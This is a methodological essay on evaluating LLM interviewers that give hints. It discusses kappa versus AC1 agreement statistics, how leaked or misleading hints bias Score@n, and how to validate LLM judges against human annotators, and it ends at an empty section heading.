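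Kappa can fall in this way even when the annotators' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two annotators each label 95% of appropriate hints and 95% of inappropriate hints correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of hints, however many are appropriate. But kappa will be 0.81 if half of the hints are appropriate, 0.61 if 90% are, and 0.25 if 98% are. An evaluator who replaces a poor interviewer with an excellent one could therefore see kappa fall sharply and wrongly conclude that the annotators had become careless.

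*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a more extreme case. Two raters classified 125 people as positive or negative and agreed on 94.4% of them, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.03. Gwet argues that such results come from a bad estimate of chance agreement and proposes a different coefficient, AC1.

AC1 rests on the assumption that annotators guess on only some of the turns, and that a guess is equally likely to be yes or no. Widespread guessing would push the labels towards an even split, so when almost all labels are the same, there was probably little guessing. If p is the overall share of yes labels, AC1 estimates the amount of guessing as 4p(1 − p). Half of the guesses will produce agreement, so

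A_e = 2p(1 − p).

The rest of the formula is the same as for kappa. In the first check above, A_e is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) = 0.89. In the balanced check, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa.

An even simpler coefficient, which several researchers invented under different names, sets chance agreement at 1/q, where q is the number of available labels. With two labels, it is 0.80 for both checks. In a later handbook chapter, *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, Gwet describes it as more resistant to these paradoxes than kappa. However, it increases when the sheet offers labels that nobody uses. Adding "both defensible" and "cannot tell" would make q 4 and raise the coefficient from 0.80 to 0.87, even if nobody chose them. Gwet dismisses this objection on the grounds that only a dishonest researcher would add dummy categories, but an evaluator here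 would have good reasons to offer all four options.

AC1 can be too high when careless annotators guess one answer much more often than the other. Two people who pass 95% of hints at random, without reading them, will agree 90.5% of the time. Their kappa will be 0, which is right, but their AC1 will be 0.90. The skilled annotators described above, working on hints of which 98% are appropriate, have almost the same AC1 (0.89), though their kappa of 0.25 at least shows that they agree more often than they would by chance.

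A low kappa can also be a useful warning. In the first check, each annotator failed seven hints, but only two of those hints were the same. If the purpose is to find the interviewer's bad hints, that is poor agreement, even though the annotators agreed on 90% of hints overall. In Gwet's example, the two raters didn't agree on any negative case.

Real evaluations show the same pattern. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had language models label whether medical answers recommended a laboratory test or a specialist. Few answers did. One pair of models agreed on 97.58% of answers with a kappa of 0.000, and another agreed on 96.24% with a kappa of 0.375. The first pair had slightly higher percent agreement, but only the second agreed more often than expected by chance.

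None of these coefficients is adequate alone when one label is rare. For two annotators, the best solution is to publish the four counts in the two-by-two table. Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer and see how many bad hints both annotators found.

### What a kappa of 0.653 means

The counts would also make Kim and colleagues' published Fleiss' kappa of 0.653 easier to interpret. The observed agreement behind it depends on the share of appropriate labels among the 100 cases, which they don't report. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

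A_o = A_e + κ(1 − A_e).

| Share of labels that are "appropriate" | Chance agreement | Observed agreement if kappa is 0.653 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 78% | 66% | 88% |
| 86% | 76% | 91.5% |
| 94% | 89% | 96% |

The 86% row is GPT-4o's feedback rate (85.8% before rounding). The 78% row is the average over all three interviewers and stages, and may be the best guess if the 100 cases were spread evenly across them.

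At 91.5% agreement, two annotators disagree about 8.5% of hints, which is a large share when only about 14% are inappropriate. Out of 100 hints, both would pass about 82, both would fail about 10, and they would disagree about the other 8 or 9. They would agree on little more than half of the 18 or so hints that at least one of them considers inappropriate. The appropriateness rate would be 82% if a hint needed both votes to pass and 90% if it needed only one.

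The coefficient is also uncertain. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) corrected the earlier formulas for its standard error. With two annotators, 100 independent hints and the label shares in the 86% row, the corrected formula gives a standard error of about 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.87. Clustering of hints within interviews would probably widen it.

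### Thresholds for acceptable agreement

Kim and colleagues describe 0.653 as "substantial" agreement. The word comes from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the neurologists' diagnoses. Kappa for those diagnoses is 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients. Both values count as "fair", which is generous given that the two neurologists disagreed about more than half of their patients.

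Other conventions are stricter. Computational linguists have often used a threshold of 0.67, and Liu, Qiu and colleagues cite a minimum of 0.60 but note that many texts recommend 0.80. The published 0.653 meets only the lowest of these three thresholds. Its interval includes all three, so 100 cases are too few to determine which standards the annotation meets.

A fixed threshold for agreement also ignores label frequency. If annotators are right 95% of the time, their agreement would fall from "almost perfect" to "substantial" to "fair" as the interviewer improved and its errors became rarer, even though the annotators were just as accurate as before.

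Artstein and Poesio suggest a better principle, that the level of agreement required should depend on the study's purpose. Disagreement about 8 or 9 hints in 100 is tolerable if the evaluator only wants to know whether GPT-4o gives better feedback than Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate was 28 points lower. It is too much if the evaluator wants to claim that an interviewer's rate is above 85%, because the rule for settling disagreements could determine whether the rate passes that threshold.

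### Agreement on the same mistake

Artstein and Poesio also warn that good agreement doesn't guarantee valid labels, because two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Suppose 24 of 100 hints are inappropriate, but 10 of those contain a mathematical error that neither annotator can spot. Both annotators mark the other 14 as inappropriate and pass everything else. Their agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but they report an appropriateness rate of 86% when the true rate is 76%.

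Flawed instructions can lead annotators to make the same mistakes, and more training on those instructions makes the problem worse. Annotators may also all trust a faulty reference solution, and colleagues from one research group may share the same idea of what a good hint looks like.

Annotators who know which model is the interviewer can also agree because they share expectations about it. For example, two annotators who expect GPT-4o to do well and Llama-3.1-8B to do badly might, without reading the turns, each pass 94% of GPT-4o's and 58% of Llama's at random. Kappa would be 0 for either model alone, but pooling equal numbers of turns from both would raise it to 0.18, entirely because of the shared expectations. This is another reason to hide the models' names and calculate agreement for each interviewer separately.

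Planting hints with known errors among the real ones can expose a mistake that all the annotators share, whereas adding more annotators of the same kind won't. Dobrowolska and colleagues did something similar to test their system. They had a model write errors of several types at two levels of difficulty, and two domain experts corrected them by hand. To check an interviewer, an evaluator could take 40 good hints and alter half of them, so that some give away the answer, some criticise a correct step and some contain a subtle false statement. The evaluator can then use the labels to estimate the annotators' sensitivity and specificity. The subtle errors matter most, because annotators who catch only the obvious ones can still agree almost perfectly.

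## Following interviewer errors into the final score

Even perfect annotators would only establish what share of the interviewer's hints are faulty, which was about 14% for GPT-4o. Whether those hints raise or lower the interviewee's score, and by how much, depends on what is wrong with them.

### The mistakes GPT-4o made

Kim and colleagues describe five kinds of mistake that GPT-4o made as an interviewer. The table adds answer leakage.

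| Mistake | Stage | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Criticising correct work | Feedback | Lowers the score |
| Repeating the same feedback | Feedback | Lowers the score a little |
| Treating the reference solution as the only valid one | Feedback | Lowers the score, or raises it if the hint reveals the method |
| Leaking the answer | Feedback | Raises the score |
| Asking about points not yet raised | Follow-up | Makes the follow-ups harder |
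| Dwelling on trivia | Follow-up | Makes the follow-ups easier |

The two follow-up mistakes don't affect Score@n, but they matter if the evaluator also uses the follow-up answers to judge how well the interviewee understands its solution.

An interviewer can criticise correct work in two ways. It can reject a right answer, which immediately lowers Score@1 because the interviewer does the grading. The interviewee may then abandon that answer. It can also rightly reject a wrong answer but identify a correct step as the error, so the interviewee looks for the mistake in the wrong place.

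Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often models give in to unexplained criticism by responding to every multiple-choice answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When allowed a long reply, three small open models abandoned 4–20% of their right answers and corrected 34–50% of their wrong ones. The corrections are less impressive than they look, because a model that drops a wrong answer and guesses among the other three options will be right a third of the time. The chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) did much worse. When told its answer was wrong, it abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

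Lee gives a formula for the change in accuracy when someone challenges every answer:

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak,

where a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. For a model that starts at 44%, correcting 34% and abandoning 20% gives a gain of about 10 points. With the chemistry model's rates, 6% and roughly 27%, the same challenge costs more than 8 points.

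An interviewer that grades accurately avoids most of this loss because it rarely challenges a right answer. If it wrongly rejected 5% of 44 right answers, or about two, an interviewee like the chemistry model would abandon at most one. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when a "teacher" model could interrupt a "student" model's reasoning. The interruptions turned right answers into wrong ones 5.4% of the time when the teacher saw the reasoning bit by bit, but only 1.2% of the time when it knew beforehand whether the student's final answer was right.

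Repeating a hint does less damage, since the interviewee still gets another attempt. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen open models up to ten attempts at olympiad mathematics problems. Scores rose by an average of 20.7 points when the models were only asked to revise their solutions, 24.7 points with feedback that each model wrote for itself, and 36.9 points with the best teacher for each model. Retrying without feedback therefore gave more than half of the improvement seen with the best teachers. An interviewee who gets a repeated hint probably loses the extra improvement that a good hint would give over a plain retry.

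When an interviewer treats the reference solution as the only valid one, the effect depends on whether the interviewee's own method would have worked. In an interview from Rontogiannis and colleagues' extended paper, o3-mini had written a recommendation program that learned its parameters in many small steps. The interviewer warned that this might take too long, told o3-mini to use the matrix method "as in the reference solution", and named the library function. If o3-mini's program would have finished in time, the hint wasted an attempt. If not, the interviewer made a design decision that o3-mini was supposed to make.

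### How much interviewers leak

Leakage rates depend heavily on how a leak is defined. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, counts a message as a leak if it gives part of the final answer, a key intermediate result that the student should have derived, or a near-equivalent of either. If the question is 2 × 12, "20 + 4" is a leak. Repeating something the student has already worked out is not a leak. This exception makes sense for interviews because later hints often restate earlier progress.

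A much narrower test is to search each hint for the exact answer. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) used this search and found the answer in about 2% of hints from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and in up to 8% from a smaller one, even though both were instructed not to reveal it. For the cake question, the search would miss "five times *y*". It can also flag a harmless hint that happens to contain the same number as the answer.

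Cupiał and colleagues instead used an LLM judge, which detected leaks in at most 5% of any teacher's messages. Leaks were more common when the teacher could see the answer or the full solution, as Kim and colleagues' interviewer can.

Teo and colleagues sorted teachers' messages about 30 brain teasers by how much of the solution each disclosed. AI teachers stated the answer in 15–20% of their messages, compared with 11–12% for human teachers. In another 45–51% of their messages, the AI teachers narrowed the problem so far that little was left to solve. Counting those as leaks too would give a rate of about 65%.

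Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, provide some evidence of how leaks affect scores. They trained several copies of a small tutor model with different penalties for conversations that leaked the solution or were otherwise poor teaching:

| Tutor | Dialogues with a leaked solution | Rise in the student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
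| Moderate penalty | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| Strong penalty | 5.4% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-4o, without this training | 35.2% | 33.1 points |

The tutor that leaked most helped the student most, at least on the problem they had just discussed. Leakage may not explain the whole difference of 15 points, because the penalty also changed how the tutors taught. GPT-4o's 35% is a rate per dialogue of up to 16 turns, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that only 14% of its individual hints in interviews were faulty.

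### A worked example

Suppose an interviewee solves 44 of 100 problems at the first attempt, and each round of good hints lets it solve 20% of those remaining. Its Score@1, Score@2 and Score@3 would then be 44%, 55% and 64%, close to the 44.4%, 56.6% and 63.6% reported for GPT-4o as an interviewee on MATH.

Suppose 14% of the hints, or about 8 of the 56, are faulty. Suppose also that the interviewed model corrects its answer on 90% of the problems where the hint leaks the answer, but on only 5% of those where the hint is misleading. Both rates are assumptions, although 5% is close to the chemistry model's correction rate.

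| Faulty hints | Problems rescued | Score@2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 × 0.20 = 11.2 | 55.2 |
| 14%, all leaks | 48.16 × 0.20 + 7.84 × 0.90 = 16.7 | 60.7 |
| 14%, half leaks and half misleading | 48.16 × 0.20 + 3.92 × 0.90 + 3.92 × 0.05 = 13.4 | 57.4 |
| 14%, all misleading | 48.16 × 0.20 + 7.84 × 0.05 = 10.0 | 54.0 |

The last three rows all have an appropriateness rate of 86%, but their scores differ by almost 7 points. In general,

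bias in Score@2 = (1 − a) × q × (r_faulty − r_good),

where a is Score@1, q is the share of faulty hints, and the two r's are the rescue rates after faulty and good hints. Leaks have more influence than misleading hints because good hints rescue only a fifth of the problems. A misleading hint can't lower the rescue rate by more than 20 points, while a leak raises it by 70. It takes nearly five misleading hints to cancel one leak.

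The 90% may be too high, since a model can be given the answer to a problem and still fail to use it. If leaked hints lead to a correct answer only 60% of the time, the bias from a 14% leak rate falls from 5.5 points to about 3, which is still more than a quarter of the true improvement of 11 points.

The same calculation also works backwards from GPT-4o's reported scores. GPT-4o improved from 44.4% to 56.6%, so it solved 22% of the problems it had first got wrong. If every faulty hint leaked the answer and 90% of those leaks led to a correct solution, then only about 11% of the good hints did, and Score@2 without the leaks would have been about 50%. This is a worst case, and nothing in the paper suggests that every faulty hint was a leak. But even with an appropriateness rate of 86%, about half of the reported improvement could have come from leaked answers.

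Leaks also favour weak interviewees, because they receive more hints. If an interviewee solves only 8 of 100 problems at first, as GPT-3.5 did on MATH, the same leaks add 9 points to its Score@2. The gap between it and the stronger interviewee then looks 3.5 points smaller than it is.

An evaluator whose annotators label leaks separately can largely correct for them. In the example, the 48 good hints led to correct answers on 20% of their problems, and applying that rate to all 56 wrong answers recovers the true score of 55. The correction assumes that leaks are no more common on hard problems. If they are, the problems that got good hints are easier than average, and the corrected score is still too high.

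### Mistakes that cluster in a few interviews

Score@3 depends on up to two hints and Score@4 on up to three, so mistakes can accumulate. Kim and colleagues call this error propagation. Accuracy over whole interviews fell by 1.6% and then 4%, less than the 9% and 18% they had expected from a calculation that treated mistakes as independent.

That calculation fits a rate of about 90% per turn. The measured feedback rate of 85.8% gives larger falls:

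| Hints so far | Chance that all are appropriate, if mistakes are independent | Fall since the first hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.8% | |
| 2 | 0.858² = 73.6% | 12 points |
| 3 | 0.858³ = 63.2% | 23 points |

The observed falls are therefore even further from independence than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues explain them by correlation between turns.

Correlation concentrates the same number of faulty hints in fewer interviews. If 85.8% of hints are faultless, 100 interviews with three hints each contain about 43 faulty ones. If faults were independent, about 37 interviews would contain at least one, and most of those would contain exactly one. If instead about 82% of interviews are faultless, only 4 points below the rate for single hints, the other 18 must contain all 43 faulty hints, an average of more than two each. An annotator who finds one faulty hint should therefore read the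 rest of that interview.

Clustering doesn't change the average bias in Score@2, which depends on one hint per problem, but it affects later scores. In the worked example with 14% leaks, suppose the rescue rates stay the same for the second hint. The bias then grows from 5.5 points at Score@2 to 8.2 at Score@3 if each hint leaks independently, but shrinks to 4.9 if the same problems leak every time, because the interviewee has already solved most of those problems after the first leak.

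Slow error propagation thus means that fewer interviews are spoiled, but it doesn't make the final score accurate, because the faulty first hints have already had their effect by the time Score@2 is measured.

### Highly rated hints that lowered scores

Rontogiannis and colleagues let us compare experts' opinions of hints with what happened to the interviewees' scores. Their experts rated 100 hints by GPT-4.1-mini from the programming interviews, 20 for each of five interviewees. The average rating was 4.32 out of 5, and averages by task type ranged from 3.9 for natural language processing to 5.0 for financial analysis and recommender systems. The benchmark has only two recommender tasks, so the 5.0 there means little.

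The experts rated most of the hints highly, but a few hints must have been poor. The standard deviation of the ratings was 1.18, which is large for an average so close to the top of the scale and is only possible if at least about 6% of the ratings were below 3.

The interviewees' results were much more mixed. These are the average percentages of requirements that their programs met, without guidance and after the interviews:

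| Interviewee | Without hints | With hints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.5 | 6.6 | −28.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 | +7.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 45.6 | −9.5 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 | +0.9 |
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 | +8.3 |

If the spreads published with these averages are standard deviations over the 55 tasks, each change of 7 to 9 points is about twice its standard error. Only the large drop for GPT-3.5-turbo is beyond reasonable doubt.

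Rontogiannis and colleagues attribute that collapse mainly to the interviewee, GPT-3.5-turbo, which has a limited context window, had trouble retaining earlier corrections, and often failed to write out the whole program again when instructed to. Even when a hint is accurate and addresses the right problem, the interviewee may break working parts of its program while fixing the faulty one.

The hints may have contributed too. The interviewer was told to raise exactly one issue at a time, but in one printed hint it asked GPT-3.5-turbo to change how it loaded the data, relabel the data, replace its word representations and add comments. That would be a lot to handle even for a stronger model.

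These scores describe the program at the end of the interview, so they can fall. An evaluator who used Score@n, which can't fall, would have missed the damage.

The rating form explains part of the mismatch. Experts rated whether a hint helped with an obstacle and gave no more detail than necessary, and a 5 meant that it did both. However, the form allowed extra detail if the interviewee would otherwise remain stuck. One hint on the form gave GPT-3.5-turbo the complete contents of a missing file to copy. Another only told o4-mini that its program met all the requirements, and an expert could hardly judge how minimal that was because it wasn't meant to help with anything.

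Some leakage was deliberate, since Rontogiannis and colleagues told the interviewer to supply the code that downloads the dataset and, if a mistake persisted, other snippets from the reference solution. This may partly explain why hints helped most with datasets and the program's environment. Rontogiannis and colleagues also didn't compare hints with a plain retry, so the gains for GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini might be partly due to the extra attempts.

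Hints from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker interviewer, received an average rating of 3.48, with most ratings near 3. These hints brought most interviewees only marginal gains and lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score. This is what one would expect if ratings tracked usefulness, but two interviewers are too few to establish a relationship.

Cupiał and colleagues' results suggest why the same interviewer could help one model and harm another. In their experiments, the choice of student (the model receiving feedback) explained at least 77% of the variation in improvement, and the choice of teacher (the model giving it) explained at most 13%. The teacher still mattered, since a given student's final score differed by 9 to 16 points on average between its best and worst teachers.

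A high rating is therefore reasonable evidence that a hint is relevant and clear, but weak evidence that it will help a given interviewee. To test whether it helps, the evaluator can have the interviewee continue from a stored wrong answer several times with the hint and several times with only "That is wrong. Try again." If the interviewee succeeds equally often either way, the hint added nothing. If the interviewee always fails without the hint and always succeeds with it, someone should check whether the hint contains the answer.

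## Using a model to check the interviewer, and checking that model

Judging by the published scores, GPT-4o sent more than 1,300 hints in the first two rounds of feedback when it interviewed two models on 500 MATH questions. Kim and colleagues' annotators labelled 162 of its hints. An evaluator can check the rest for leaks and false criticism by giving an LLM judge the annotators' criteria and running it on every turn. But the judge is also a language model and may miss the same errors the interviewer makes, so the evaluator first has to compare the judge's labels with human labels.

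### Setting up a fair comparison

The judge should get the same instruction sheet, reference solution and part of the conversation as the annotators. The evaluator should also hide from it whatever the annotators couldn't see, such as the interviewer's name and the later turns. Otherwise a disagreement could come from different information rather than poor judgment.

Asking the judge about one criterion at a time also helps. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied how chatbots reply to users who describe delusions or hallucinations. Two people and three LLM judges assessed 64 replies on seven yes-or-no criteria. Each query to an LLM judge contained only one criterion, the user's message and the reply. This takes seven times as many queries as one combined prompt, but the judge's answer on one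 criterion can't influence its answer on the next.

Evaluators usually revise the judge's prompt several times, and they need to keep some human labels out of this process. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt would each agree with people on 80% of turns in the long run. On a sample of 50 turns, the best-scoring version would agree on about 90% by luck, if the versions made unrelated mistakes. On a separate test set, its agreement would probably fall back to around 80%, so an evaluator who reported the 90% would be overstating it. Reese and colleagues used 3 of their 19 user messages to refine the criteria and kept the other 16 for the comparison. In an interviewer check, the evaluator should split the labels by seed question, because turns about the same question often contain the same mistake.

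The judge should preferably come from a different model family than the interviewer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge may give high scores to text with errors that its own model family systematically fails to recognise. If GPT-4o sends a bad hint because it misread the reference solution, a judge running on GPT-4o may well misread the solution the same way.

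### The judge in InterviewPlayground

InterviewPlayground, which tests AI systems that interview people, relies on LLM judges for most of its measures. To validate the judges, Ivey and colleagues had three experts in qualitative research each rate 100 excerpts, 50 from interviews with people and 50 from interviews with simulated participants. Each expert gave six ratings per excerpt, for a total of 1,800. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same excerpts using the same information and rubrics.

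For five of the measures, they report Krippendorff's alpha among the experts and between the judge and the median expert rating. The last column is a rough estimate of what a fourth expert, no better or worse than the other three, would have scored against the same median:

| Measure | Among the experts | Judge and median expert | Estimate for a fourth expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptiveness | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
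| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Leading questions | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Support and rapport | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Unclear questions | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Ivey and colleagues call the two levels of agreement comparable, and the judge's figure is higher on three measures. However, the median of three experts' ratings is easier to match than a single expert's rating, because one expert's mistake lowers the agreement among the experts but usually doesn't change the median.

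For a yes-or-no label, the median is the majority vote. Suppose each expert labels 90% of questions correctly, their mistakes are independent, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. Two experts then agree on 82% of questions, an alpha of 0.64. The majority vote of three experts is right 97.2% of the time, so a fourth expert agrees with it on 87.8% of questions, an alpha of 0.76. The fourth expert therefore appears more accurate than the others but isn't. A judge that was right 84% of the time would also have an alpha of 0.64 against the majority vote, so it would seem to match the experts even though it made 60% more mistakes than any of them.

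Under these assumptions, if the experts' own alpha is α, a fourth expert should score about

α(3 − α)/2

against the majority. This gives the last three estimates in the table, and they would hardly change if only 15% of questions were leading. The estimates for adaptiveness and coherence, which have four-point scales, come from a similar calculation with bell-curve errors.

By this standard, the judge did about as well as another expert on the two scales and less well on the other three measures. For unclear questions, an alpha of 0.60 against the majority would mean the judge got 18% of labels wrong, compared with 11% for a single expert. With only 100 excerpts and no published confidence intervals, none of the gaps is conclusive alone. The experts may also have shared some mistakes, and a judge that avoided those mistakes would be marked wrong.

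Two further details could have made the judge look better than it is. Ivey and colleagues don't report holding out any excerpts while developing the judge's prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro also played the simulated participants, and conversations may be easier for a judge to follow when the same model wrote one side of them. Separate figures for the human and simulated excerpts would have been useful.

For the sixth rating, the judge and the experts listed which planned topics each excerpt covered. The judge's lists and the experts' lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.69. Jaccard similarity is the number of topics on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 would score 2/4, or 0.5. Without a matching figure for how similar the experts' lists were to each other, 0.69 is hard to interpret.

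*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same mismatch. It compared its judges with the majority label of five experts on 135 items each. Kappa was 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77 for three kinds of judgment, and each value fell within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. A majority of five is even easier to agree with than a majority of three, so a judge could fall within that range while being less accurate than a typical expert.

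Agreement with at least one expert is the easiest target to meet. If two experts disagree about a yes-or-no label, any judge will agree with one of them. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

A fairer comparison gives the judge and the people the same target. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, do this by comparing the judge with one person at a time. Three annotators and 54 language models scored 1,994 answers by how well they matched reference answers. For each model, the researchers averaged its Cohen's kappa with the three annotators and calculated

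z = (κ_judge − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of kappa for the three pairs of annotators. They call a model human-like if z is between −1 and 1. If z is above 1, they call the model super-consistent, because it agrees with people more than people agree with each other. This could mean that the model makes fewer mistakes than the annotators, or that it ignores subtleties that they reasonably disagree about.

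Models also had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Of the 54 models, 36 did, and 27 of those also passed the kappa test, 23 as human-like and 4 as super-consistent. Correlation alone isn't enough because a judge can rank answers the way people do but score them all too low. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a judge with a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45 and a z-score of −15.2.

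The weak point of the z-score is σ, which is calculated from only three kappas, one for each pair of annotators. If those kappas are 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72, a judge with a kappa of 0.68 fails, with a z-score of −1.2. If they are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, a judge with only 0.63 passes, with a z-score of −0.9. A worse judge can therefore pass when agreement varies more between pairs, and labelling more answers wouldn't reliably fix this.

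The published z-scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. All the models were compared with the same annotators, so models with equal kappas should get equal z-scores. But GPT-4o has a kappa of 0.728 and a z-score of −1.55, while Llama-3.1-8B has a kappa of 0.730 and a z-score of −2.73. Han and colleagues write that the human average varies with the model in the group, which the formula doesn't explain. It would be simpler to report the difference between κ_judge and μ with a confidence interval.

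Llama-3.1-70B passed the test with a kappa of 0.798, and GPT-4o failed, although it gave better feedback in Kim and colleagues' interviews. The tasks differ, but this is some reason not to assume that the best interviewer will also be the best judge.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test to help evaluators decide whether to use the judge or recruit another annotator. The test needs at least three annotators and a sample of 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the judge each agree with the remaining annotators.

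Here is an invented example in which annotators A, B and C label 100 hints. Their labels are about as consistent as those in Kim and colleagues' check, and each annotator passes 86 hints:

| Labels | Hints |
|---|---|
| All three pass the hint | 80 |
| Only one annotator fails it | 6 (two for each annotator) |
| Only one annotator passes it | 6 (two for each annotator) |
| All three fail it | 8 |

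Suppose the judge passes every hint without reading it. Leaving out A, the calculation goes as follows:

1. B and C both pass 82 hints. The judge agrees with them on all 82, and A agrees on 80, so the judge does better on 2 hints.
2. B and C both fail 10 hints. A agrees with them on 8, and the judge agrees on none, so A does better on 8 hints.
3. B and C disagree about the other 8 hints. Whatever A and the judge choose, each agrees with exactly one of them, so these hints are ties.
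4. The judge does at least as well as A on 92 hints, and A does at least as well as the judge on 98. The two "advantage probabilities" are 0.92 and 0.98.

A statistical test then checks whether 0.92 is significantly higher than 0.98 − ε. The allowance ε is there because a judge costs less than a person, so the evaluator may accept slightly worse labels. If ε is 0.15, the judge has to beat 0.83, which it does by almost three standard errors. The judge needed to beat only half of the annotators. The results for B and C are the same, so it beats all three, even after a correction for running three tests.

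A judge that never finds a bad hint can therefore pass the basic test if most hints are good and the allowance is large. With an allowance of 0.10, it would fail. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, and an interviewer check will usually need it. The evaluator should also fix the allowance, ε, before seeing the results and run an always-pass judge through the test. If that judge passes, the test is too weak.

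Calderon and colleagues tried six models, each with four prompting methods. On nine of ten datasets, at least one combination passed. This is encouraging, but the best of 24 combinations will tend to look better than it is, so an evaluator should choose the judge on one set of labels and test it on another.

Small teams often have different people label different turns. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to this situation. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's label. The judge passes if agreement within the mixed panels is not meaningfully worse than agreement within the all-human panels. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

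### Mistakes that a good average hides

Even a fair comparison between a model and human raters can miss a serious weakness if it combines several criteria. In Reese and colleagues' study of replies to users with psychosis, the two human raters had a kappa of 0.80 and then settled their disagreements by discussion. Against the resulting labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, and two openly available models, Qwen and Kimi K2, had 0.68 and 0.56. For single criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

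Gemini agreed perfectly with the consensus on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which is easy to check because the suggestion is either in the text or not. Whether a reply encourages or embellishes a delusion is much harder to judge. On that criterion, a majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of only 0.34, compared with 0.74 overall. With 64 replies per criterion, the kappa for each one is imprecise, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Overall, the majority vote was no better than Gemini alone.

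Criteria for hints also differ in how hard they are to judge. A judge can easily find a hint that states the final answer, but it has to understand the problem to tell whether a hint leaves the interviewee anything to work out. If the evaluator averages the harder criteria with easy ones such as repetition, the judge could have a good overall kappa and still miss most of the subtle leaks. Those misses are the most serious errors because leaks can raise an interviewee's score much more than misleading hints lower it.

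A judge can also do well because the sample contains few difficult errors. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026), a language model played patients talking to a program for choosing antidepressants. The simulated patients expressed 96.6% of 8,210 medical concepts accurately. An LLM judge had a kappa of 0.78 with the human annotators, compared with 0.73 among the annotators. The researchers also deliberately altered some concepts and tested annotators and judges on them. According to Li and colleagues, the judge's kappa on the altered concepts was only 0.24.

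Part of this drop may occur because kappa falls when nearly all items have the same label, as they might in a set of planted errors. The share of altered concepts that the judge caught would be easier to interpret than kappa. Still, the result is a good reason to run the judge on planted bad hints as well as on an ordinary sample. The evaluator can reuse the altered hints that tested the human annotators, and report separately how many leaks, false criticisms and subtle mathematical errors the judge catches.

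Some evaluators test a judge by replacing it with other judges. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behaviour such as flattery and failing to disclose that they are AI. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether a model violated each of the benchmark's 3,147 checks. The researchers compared this judge with people and also replaced it with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Replacing it hardly changed the ranking of the models (the Spearman correlation was at least 0.96, where 1 means an identical order), so the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of judge. The violation rates are less certain, because all three judges could miss the same subtle violations.

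Claude Opus 4.6 also helped select the checks. A check entered the benchmark only if this judge had found a violation in a reply by one of three older models. If the judge can't recognise some kind of violation, checks for that kind will be missing from the benchmark, and using a better judge later won't add them. Having people label only the turns that a judge has flagged creates the same problem.

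### Correcting the judge's rate

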